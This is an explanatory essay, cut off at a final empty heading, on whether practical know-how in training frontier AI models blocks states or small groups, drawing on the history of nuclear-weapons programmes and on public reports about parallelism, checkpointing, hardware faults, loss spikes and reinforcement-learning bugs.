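# Know-how in training frontier AI models as a barrier to states and to small groups

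## Tacit knowledge and the parts of a training run

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability of its time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train such models by running a program for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers until the model does its tasks well. Training at this scale takes chips, electricity, money and data, as well as know-how, the practical knowledge needed to complete a run, such as how to keep thousands of processors working together, prepare the text and find out why a run is going wrong. Some of this know-how is available in papers and open code. The rest stays inside the companies, in their files and in the heads of their staff.

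Governments that want to limit who can build the most capable models have mostly tried to control chips. Know-how may be a second barrier, even for those who obtain the chips. The claim at issue is that this barrier would stop small groups but not states. A small group here means a few to a few dozen people without state backing, such as a small firm, a criminal group or a militant group. Testing the claim requires some understanding of what happens in a training run and what kind of knowledge the work takes.

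### The stages of a run

The work starts with data. Engineers collect text from web pages, books, scientific papers and code, remove duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind of text to keep, and split the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A frontier developer needs trillions of tokens.

Pre-training comes next and usually takes longest. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training sets. At each step the program feeds the model a batch of text and has it predict each token from the ones before it. The program then measures the error, called the loss, works out how a small change in each weight would affect it, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times. Engineers watch the loss fall and periodically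 save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which they can restart after a fault.

After pre-training, a model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training. They first train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The model attempts tasks whose results a program or a person can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely in future.

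Evaluation, the testing of the model, happens throughout this process. Developers test the results of ablations, small experiments that change one choice in the recipe to see whether it helps. Most ablations come before the main run. Developers also test checkpoints during the run and the finished model after it. A developer with poor tests will pick the wrong recipe and may not find out until it has paid for the main run.

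### Training compute

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run takes. For pre-training, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more.

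Few frontier developers still publish both numbers, so this example uses an older model. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024 (anyone may download its weights), has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose 16,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would finish in about 5.9 million seconds, a little over two months.

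That calculation already depends on know-how. The best Nvidia chips of that generation were rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the example assumes that the team gets 40% of the rated speed. A team that gets 20% from the same chips needs more than four months, or twice as many chips.

The rule needs adjusting for many recent models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, so N should count only those. RL needs a different calculation because the model must generate its attempts, at about two operations per weight per token, before it learns from them. The rule also covers only one successful run. Ablations, abandoned runs and restarts use additional compute, though a developer who starts with another developer's finished recipe can skip many of them.

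### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. As Dennis recalls in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Polanyi summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that weapons design depends on knowledge that designers have but that no diagram or equation contains. In their view, if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would largely have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it.

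*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the study almost unchanged and defines explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that can be put into words or symbols, and so can be stored, copied and passed on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put fully into words. People who lack it must either learn it through prolonged contact with someone who has it or create it again for themselves, and MacKenzie sees no reason in principle why it should be easier to create the second time. Tacit knowledge can also die out, unlike explicit knowledge in wide circulation.

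The definition combines kinds of knowledge that matter in different ways for AI. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into three types, and a version of his scheme fits here.

Some knowledge is missing from the documents only because nobody has written it down, or because those who did keep it secret. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran. The country's engineers had the materials and plenty of information on how to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that the traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Iran lost a number of centrifuges, and probably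 some weeks, for lack of a simple written instruction to wear gloves.

Bodily skill is different because the person who has it often cannot explain it. According to Dennis, when biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. American weapons plants also relied on this kind of skill to make one warhead. Engineers tried several instruments for judging when a metal surface was clean enough to bond, but MacKenzie reports that none matched a worker's eye.

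A team also has knowledge that no member has alone. Each person knows a part, and the whole depends on who checks whose work, who knows whom to ask, and whose hunches have turned out well.

Training an AI model takes very little bodily skill, but a great deal of knowledge that someone could write down and a fair amount that a team holds collectively. Unlike most crafts, the work also leaves a record. Each run has its code, a file of settings, and logs that record the loss and the faults minute by minute, and another computer can execute the code unchanged. In nuclear weapons production, by contrast, an American source whom MacKenzie quotes admitted that documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Outsiders can therefore copy more of the know-how in AI training than in a laboratory craft, if they can get access to it.

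Software work also depends partly on tacit knowledge. By the 1980s American weapons designers worked largely through computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, and the designers among them insisted that they still needed judgement to know which outputs to trust and which approximations would do. One had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and had given up. Even a new designer who knew the right physics needed about five years to become useful. Many of the designers wanted to keep nuclear testing legal, which gave them a reason to stress the limits of the programs, but the computer specialists interviewed did not claim that the programs were enough either.

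AI developers have one large advantage over those designers. A nuclear test was expensive, rare and hard to measure from the inside, whereas an AI team can run hundreds of small experiments and inspect every number in them. This should help the team rebuild lost or missing judgement faster, at least for problems that show up in small runs. Some problems appear only at full scale, where each attempt is costly.

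### Copying a laser and copying a bomb

The historical studies show what happens when capable people try to reproduce a complicated device from a description. None of them concerns AI, so they apply to it only by analogy.

In the classic study, published in 1974, Collins asked scientists at several British laboratories how they had learned to make a TEA laser work. This is a carbon dioxide laser that operates at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970, and the British laboratories were trying to build their own in the early 1970s. Nobody had succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in touch with someone who had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success. Advice from a go-between who had never built one did not help. Written sources fell short partly because the builders themselves did not know which details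 mattered. The length of one electrical lead turned out to be crucial, and a builder who had not noticed this could not include it in a paper. The sample was small, but the scientists were professional laser physicists and the device fitted on a bench. Dennis describes a similar pattern with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it, but even a leading experimentalist in Washington brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure that his would work.

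The same question arises for nuclear bomb programmes, which had far greater means. The first programme had no one to copy, and its leaders badly underestimated the work. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, MacKenzie writes, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The biggest shock came from physics in the first half of 1944, when the laboratory found that plutonium made in reactors contained a second isotope, which gave off neutrons at an unexpectedly high rate. A bomb that fired one piece of this plutonium into another would probably go off too early, so the laboratory turned to implosion instead.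 Many of the hardest problems, though, were in engineering. Implosion needs a shell of high explosive that squeezes the metal core evenly from all sides, and the laboratory used more than 20,000 explosive castings in eighteen months of research on that shell.

The Soviet Union set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the bomb with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design, first asked for 70 people and ended up with many times that number. He later said that his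 scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

Khariton had reason to stress his own team's part, and the stolen papers clearly helped. He learned from them which design worked. With the papers and the official American history of the project, the Soviet team could follow fewer lines of work at once and begin with plutonium without an equally urgent effort to enrich uranium. These sources helped the team choose what to do, but it still had to learn to cast the explosive, fire the detonators together and train the staff, and the country had to build a nuclear industry.

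Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, out of a staff of 3,000. After the war some of them wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would save Britain from repeating most of the laboratory's work. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle. But they had been spread across the divisions of Los Alamos, each seeing only a part of the work, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium. The first plan for British atomic research called for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. Britain's difficulty suggests that when knowledge is spread across a large team, a few of its members can take only part of it with them.

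MacKenzie gives the approximate dates.

| Programme | Start | First test | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Published nuclear physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Former Los Alamos staff and their manual |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and some shredded notes on implosion |

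The later nuclear weapons programmes all took longer than the first, but it is unclear how much of the delay came from missing know-how. Each state also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody can tell how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. MacKenzie acknowledges this and declines to estimate how many years the design would take. It is similarly hard to separate the causes in AI, because a developer who falls behind usually lacks both chips and experience.

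Two later cases help show whether a blueprint or good equipment can make up for missing know-how. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, and Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. Iraq spent heavily on foreign furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and software, but its programme, which began in the mid-1970s, had not produced a bomb by 1991. Inspectors put much of the blame on a shortage of skilled staff. An Israeli air raid in 1981 also set the programme back by wrecking the reactor that would probably have supplied its plutonium.

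The first nuclear tests of the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes all worked, which is evidence against the view that the crucial knowledge could pass only from person to person. The first two bombs from Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, fizzled in 1953, even though it had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. But those bombs used a new kind of core, so this was hardly a failure to copy.

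The successful states did have a base of trained people. Carrigan found that they almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of a weapons programme. They sent their own scientists abroad in the early years, often to civilian nuclear laboratories, then brought them home. Skill from a related field could replace some of the contact with bomb designers that these states lacked.

### Three physicists and a paper bomb

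The best-known counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 Livermore hired young physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing of weapons work, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive of military value from unclassified sources. Two worked on it at a time, and a third joined when one left. The laboratory gave them basic computing and technical support. By April 1967, after about three person-years, they had a design for a plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two basic types, and the laboratory's weapons experts appear to have judged it credible. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that published newly declassified records of the project, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

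The three never built their bomb, so they never had to cast an explosive lens or machine plutonium, and experts judged their design without a test. The experiment convincingly showed that three newcomers with a library could produce a plausible design. But the Soviet team had a design in 1945 that was about to work at full scale, and it still needed four years to build a bomb. Both results make sense if the design was the smaller part of the job. Similarly, a published model architecture contains what three good graduates could have worked out, but leaves out most of what a company learns by running it on thousands of chips.

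In making the 1995 argument, MacKenzie lists three reservations. First, people who know that a thing is possible will work at it with more confidence and less waste. Second, useful tacit knowledge can come from other industries, such as nuclear power or the military use of shaped explosives. Third, the big state programmes may have been needlessly ambitious, and there may be a cruder path that nobody has tried. The first two apply directly to AI because every developer now knows that large models work, and thousands of engineers have trained smaller ones.

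The third matters most for small groups. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that people with stolen plutonium could make a crude bomb using plastic explosive and kitchen bowls. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which held that a terrorist group could build one but would need people with expertise in several fields. MacKenzie leaves open whether a small group could succeed, because there is no known attempt.

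Later writers treat tacit knowledge as one of several things a weapon depends on, rather than the only one. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats its erosion as one part of dismantling a large system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. Dennis stresses that what counts as tacit changes over time, as manufacturers build skills into equipment that anyone can buy. On that view, the know-how barrier in AI also changes over time, and an estimate from two years ago may already be wrong.

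### What "barrier" can mean

People who call know-how a barrier may mean that a newcomer without it will spend more, take longer, or never succeed at any price it can pay. The newcomer spends more because it pays for failed runs and experiments that an experienced team would have skipped. The nuclear evidence supports the claims about cost and delay much better than the claim that the newcomer never succeeds. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to halt a weapons programme, but that the programme will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

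Cost and delay can still stop an attempt, depending on who is making it. An actor gives up when it runs out of money or patience, and a state has far more of both than a group of twenty people. A failed training run that sets a large company back a month could put a small firm out of business. Delay also gives others time to intervene. As far as anyone can tell, Iraq could have solved every problem in its weapons programme with more years, but war and inspections ended the programme first.

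The effect of a delay also depends on the developer's target. If a developer wants to match the frontier as it moves, a steady delay of a year keeps it a year behind for as long as the delay lasts. A developer that wants only a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best model of 2024, will get there a year late. Reaching that level also gets cheaper over time, as researchers publish better methods and chips improve. If the cost halved every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), a run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years.

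Weapons designers recognised a similar difference. Their most advanced warheads were small, light and "near the cliff", meaning that a slight error could ruin the explosion, and everyone involved agreed that such designs needed experienced judgement. Larger and cruder bombs tolerated larger errors, and MacKenzie allows that the need for judgement there was open to dispute. An AI company competing for customers has to work near the limit of what anyone can do, but a group that wants a model for one harmful purpose may not have to. A lack of know-how could therefore keep a well-funded state a year behind the leading laboratories without stopping a much poorer group from reaching a level that those laboratories passed long ago.

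## Keeping a large training run going and finding its faults

The know-how a developer needs depends partly on how many chips it uses. Some problems that hardly arise on a few hundred chips take up much of the work on tens of thousands. Most developers train on GPUs, chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. A server usually holds eight GPUs, and a fast network links the servers into a cluster.

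### Splitting the model across processors

The team first has to split the model as well as the data across GPUs, because the model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory. At two bytes each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes, and each GPU Meta used had 80 gigabytes of memory. That memory also had to hold the corrections calculated at each step (the gradients) and the running averages used to apply them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, together describe the main methods for splitting the work.

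In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs works on its own share of the batch. At the end of the step they add up their gradients, so every copy of the model gets the same update. The basic version saves no memory because each GPU or group keeps the whole model. Both teams used a version in which a GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them.

Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across several GPUs, each of which does part of the same matrix multiplication. The GPUs have to exchange results inside every layer, and only the links within a server are fast enough for that. Both teams limited tensor parallelism to groups of eight GPUs in their largest models.

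Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a block of consecutive layers and passes the data from one group to the next, as on an assembly line. Some GPUs sit idle while the line fills and empties. In Meta's scheme, the ratio of idle time to working time is

(P − 1) / (V × M)

P is the number of stages in the pipeline, M is the number of pieces engineers split the batch into, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers on each GPU. With 16 stages, 16 pieces and one block per GPU, the ratio of idle to working time is 15/16, so the GPUs idle almost as long as they work. With four blocks per GPU, the ratio falls to 15/64, or about 23%.

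Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. Engineers place the experts on different GPUs, and the program sends each token's data to the GPUs that hold its experts. For very long documents, engineers can also split the text across GPUs.

For text of ordinary length, Meta combined 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, using 16,384 GPUs in total (8 × 16 × 128). The *K2-Horizon* team did not use pipeline parallelism because, with an earlier model, the idle time it caused had outweighed the memory savings.

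Anyone can download software that supports all four methods, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM. But *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account by the model-hosting company Hugging Face of how it trained a small model, rates Megatron-LM as hard for beginners and puts its core at 93,000 lines of code. The team still has to choose a combination of methods that suits its model and network. Meta built its own tools to estimate memory use and speed for different layouts.

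### Measuring how much of the hardware the run uses

A poor layout does not cause an error message. Engineers detect it by measuring model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. With the rule for training compute, this is

MFU = (6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × rated speed of one chip)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives Meta's figure as 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% with long documents. Hugging Face aimed for about 30% on 384 GPUs. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached 55% on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The models and set-ups differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the teams.

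Measuring utilisation is simple with open software, but finding out what is holding it down takes longer. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, trained it on a cluster of 60 servers with Nvidia's then new B200 chips. When they went from 16 servers to 60, the speed fell from 5,500 tokens a second to 4,267 (presumably per GPU), and they had to rearrange the data parallelism to recover it. Fixing a mismatch between number formats in the router made training 13.7% faster, and removing unnecessary padding gained another 14.5%. If the two gains multiply, they were equivalent to having about 30% more chips.

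Solar Open's report is public, so later users of the same chips and software can avoid these faults. But part of the trouble came from software that did not yet fully support the new chips, and the first teams to use each generation of hardware have to learn about such problems during their own runs.

### Hardware failures and checkpoints

In ordinary training, every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed GPU stops all the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta had 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of these for maintenance or changes to the run. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the GPUs and their memory.

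Those 54 days come to about 21.2 million GPU-hours, with one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. If the same rate held elsewhere, a run on 384 GPUs would be interrupted every five or six days and a run on 100,000 GPUs every half-hour.

The defence is to save checkpoints. A team that saves often spends more time saving, and a team that saves seldom loses more work at each failure. Let s be the time a save takes, T the time between saves, and M the average time between failures. The run spends about s/T of its time saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so the run also loses about T/(2M) to work that it has to repeat. The total is smallest when

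T = √(2 × s × M)

J. W. Young published this rule in 1974. At that interval, the run loses about √(2 × s / M) of its time. The results below assume that each save takes one minute.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 5.5 days | 2.1 hours | 1.6% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |

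The calculation assumes that GPUs fail independently and at a constant rate, that each save stops training for a minute whatever the size of the cluster, and that a restart takes no time. Meta lost less than 10% of its time even with restarts included, which is better than the table's figure, so its saves must have stopped training for less than a minute. If each save stops training for five seconds, the losses in the table fall to 0.5%, 3% and 7%. Fast saving takes equipment as well as skill. Meta's storage system had 7,500 servers, and bursts of checkpoint data still filled its capacity for short periods.

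Failure rates also vary widely. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, the training run for the open model BLOOM lost one or two GPUs a week on a cluster of 384, which fits the table. But the run for Meta's earlier OPT model had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs, about one per 8,300 GPU-hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar rate for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs, with 7.9 hours between failures. Both Meta rates are about six times Llama 3's. Even at those rates, a team with 384 GPUs would lose only about 4% of its time to repeating work and saving checkpoints, if each save took one minute.

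A small team can therefore manage with simple methods. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in when another failed, and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a new cluster, where engineers resubmitted the job by hand after each error. On Meta's 16,384 GPUs, by contrast, a failure came every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to step in significantly only three times in the 54 days. Public reports now describe the routine of saving checkpoints, swapping servers and restarting, and open tools can do most of it.

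At 100,000 GPUs this routine starts to break down. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the time between failures at Meta at 18 minutes. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. Part of the delay came from connecting the GPUs to one another, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with software Meta had already adapted. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which the same step took 1,000 seconds on only 2,048 GPUs.

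Meta solved this by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group drops out and restarts. The other groups keep training, and the returning group copies the current state from them. This cut the stall to about 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

The gain from the new method depends on how often the GPUs fail. Meta lost only 3–5% of its training time with its earlier method on 32,000 GPUs, where a recurring job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, assuming eight GPUs per server, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes instead of every 18, and the earlier method would leave about 80% of the time for training. Meta has published the design of the new method, but few organisations have a cluster they could try it on.

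### Telling a hardware fault from a bug or a bad recipe

Many failures produce an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) separates these explicit failures from implicit ones, in which the job hangs, slows down or trains strangely for no obvious reason. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures across all its training jobs, so about one failure in seven was implicit. Engineers also stopped jobs 9,582 times, mostly to change the code or try new settings.

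The hardest hardware fault to find is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs responsible. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from faulty numbers to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of the model's two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

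Engineers narrow down an unexplained fault by changing one thing at a time. If they rerun the same steps on other machines and the fault disappears, they suspect the hardware. If it appears on every server they test individually, they suspect the software. If it returns at the same step on healthy machines, the cause may be the data or the recipe. These tests work best when training is deterministic, meaning that the same input gives exactly the same output. Meta built a tool that runs such training on each server and compares the results, because a server whose results differ from the rest is probably faulty.

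Hugging Face went through several of these tests when it launched SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. Within hours, training slowed sharply. The slowdowns coincided with slow disk reads, and the engineers found that the shared storage was nearly full and kept moving parts of the data set elsewhere. They copied the data to each server's own disks, but the slowdowns continued. This time they could reproduce them on any single server, which ruled out a broken machine. The slowdowns shrank when the engineers set a shorter planned run, which led them to the data loader, the program that feeds text to the GPUs. It was building an index that grew with the number of steps. They switched to an older loader, but then the loss became noisy. The older loader read long files in order, so one long file of poor code could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data in advance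 and relaunched.

### The shared random seed in SmolLM3

The relaunched run looked healthy for two days, with steady speed, falling loss, and rising scores on test questions. But after about one trillion tokens, the engineers compared the scores with those of SmolLM2, their previous model, at the same point in its training. The new model was doing worse, although it had better data and 3 billion parameters, compared with SmolLM2's 1.7 billion.

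The team had already tested each change to the architecture and the data in small runs, so it suspected the training software. The most obvious remaining difference was tensor parallelism, which split each layer of SmolLM3 between two GPUs, whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the new recipe twice, with and without tensor parallelism. The model trained with tensor parallelism had a higher loss and lower scores.

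They then compared the weights of the two models and found the cause. A model's weights start out as random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The two halves of each layer should have started out independently random, but the two GPUs that shared the layer had used the same seed. Training still improved the model, but less efficiently. They fixed this by adding each GPU's position in its group to the seed, which took a couple of lines of code.

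The small test runs had missed the bug because they also used tensor parallelism, so both versions in each comparison had the same fault. Hugging Face caught the bug only because it had saved checkpoints from an earlier model with a similar recipe.

The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted the run from the beginning. It lost about two days on 384 GPUs, or roughly 20,000 GPU-hours, 9% of the planned run. The same share of Meta's 54 days would be about 1.9 million GPU-hours. Hugging Face judged that continuing the original run would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

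The corrected code is now public, so its users don't need to find this bug again. The playbook also recommends comparing a run with an earlier model's checkpoints. Knowing when to distrust a run that looks normal is harder to write down. But this skill does not require a large cluster. The bug appears with only two GPUs, and a team could catch it with a test that takes little compute, if it thought to run one.

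### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training error. Most spikes pass within a few steps and do no lasting harm, but sometimes the loss stays high and the run may not recover by itself. Engineers usually respond by restarting the run from an earlier checkpoint.

Keeping a run going can take a lot of work, as it did for the largest model in *K2-Horizon*. A monitoring program read the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss stayed too high. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but 40 times during pre-training the run had to go back further than the latest one. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but in five of six attempts the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Only a return to step 196,000 got the run past that point. More spikes followed, and the run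 resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a return to step 200,000 got it through. The team deliberately set no limit on restarts from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures signal that an engineer should decide how far back to go.

Large models have more of this trouble, but size alone does not explain it. The *K2-Horizon* team trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model on the same batches in the same order. They had to roll the smaller model back past its latest checkpoint 43 times and the larger one 13 times. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a much smaller run, the program skipped five updates whenever the gradient became unusually large, which happened on only two batches in the whole run.

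Researchers have several explanations for spikes. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, may be too high, or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights) may rely on outdated averages. A batch may contain strange text. Training programs also round numbers to save memory and time, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) treats rounding errors as a further cause. It distinguishes the event that sets off a spike from the instability that makes the model vulnerable to one. *EnergyCal* (2026) replayed two spikes in 14 variants, each changing a single update, and none of the changes prevented the spike. This result offers some support for the distinction, but two hand-picked spikes are a small sample, and the experiment did not establish what caused them.

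The best-known remedy comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (unrelated to the K2-Horizon models). Its developers used Muon, an optimiser that lets a model learn more from each token than the usual AdamW does. But in a medium-sized test, Muon caused trouble in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Attention scores each earlier token by multiplying its "key" by the current token's "query". The largest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that often leads to spikes.

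The remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head (one of several units that compute attention in parallel) after every update. If S is above 100, the program multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, it halves both sets of weights, and the score falls to 100. This is slightly simplified, because the real rule treats some parts of the weights differently. Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. Its developers did not train a second full-sized model without QK-Clip, so the evidence that the method prevented spikes comes from smaller runs. They also found that exploding scores are less common with AdamW. The K2-Horizon models used AdamW and still had many spikes, so QK-Clip evidently addresses only one cause of them.

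Other developers have adopted QK-Clip, though it did not work everywhere as published. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which appeared eight months after the Kimi report, describes open Nvidia software that includes it. In the model that *Motif 3* (2026) describes, several attention heads share the same key weights. QK-Clip repeatedly shrank these weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. The team had to change how QK-Clip divides the reduction between queries and keys. The team did not have to invent a method, but it still needed people who could see why the published one was failing.

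*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports a different cause. In its models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, spikes occurred alongside extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router seemed to make these values worse. Returning to a checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek found that it could reduce the problem by choosing the experts for each token with a slightly older version of the weights, which broke the feedback between the router and the rest of the model. This slowed training by about 20%, so the training software switched it on only for a time after a spike. Capping certain values inside the experts at 10 also helped. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

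*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike and credits detailed monitoring of the optimiser and the experts, which let the team deal with problems early. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes early runs in which the loss initially fell normally, but then the router sent tokens to the experts more and more unevenly and progress stalled. Lowering the learning rate and two other changes did not help. The team then added a penalty called z-loss to stabilise training, but a bug in the code set its strength to zero. An engineer could easily conclude from such a run that z-loss does not work.

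Most of these remedies are now public, and some are in open software, but a team still has to work out which one its run needs. The size of the gradients is little help. *K2-Horizon* reports that it predicted a spike only in the last ten steps beforehand, when the spike may already have begun.

### Faults in reinforcement learning

RL adds a second large program to the run. One program generates attempts at the tasks, and the other uses the scores to update the weights and sends the new weights back to the first. Developers usually write the first for speed of generation and the second for training, so the two do arithmetic slightly differently. Because computers round after each addition, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The two programs can therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. These differences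 add up over attempts of many thousands of tokens, so the model learns from attempts that it would have made with different probabilities, and the loss curve may not show the problem.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a laborious way to prevent this. DeepSeek rewrote the basic routines for attention and matrix multiplication so that a token gets exactly the same result, to the last bit, wherever it sits in a batch. It wanted results to match exactly across pre-training, post-training and the finished model in use. This ruled out some standard ways of dividing work within a GPU, and DeepSeek had to find other ways to recover most of the lost speed. The routines also make it easier to trace a loss spike to its numerical cause. The report is evidence that DeepSeek thought such mismatches worth preventing, but it does not show how often they ruin a run. The principle is public and DeepSeek has released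 some of the routines, but a team with a different architecture would have to adapt them itself.

Simpler mistakes also occur in post-training. While preparing SmolLM3's data, Hugging Face accidentally deleted every system message, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The benchmark scores did not reveal the mistake, which the engineers found by talking to the model.

### What only a large run can teach

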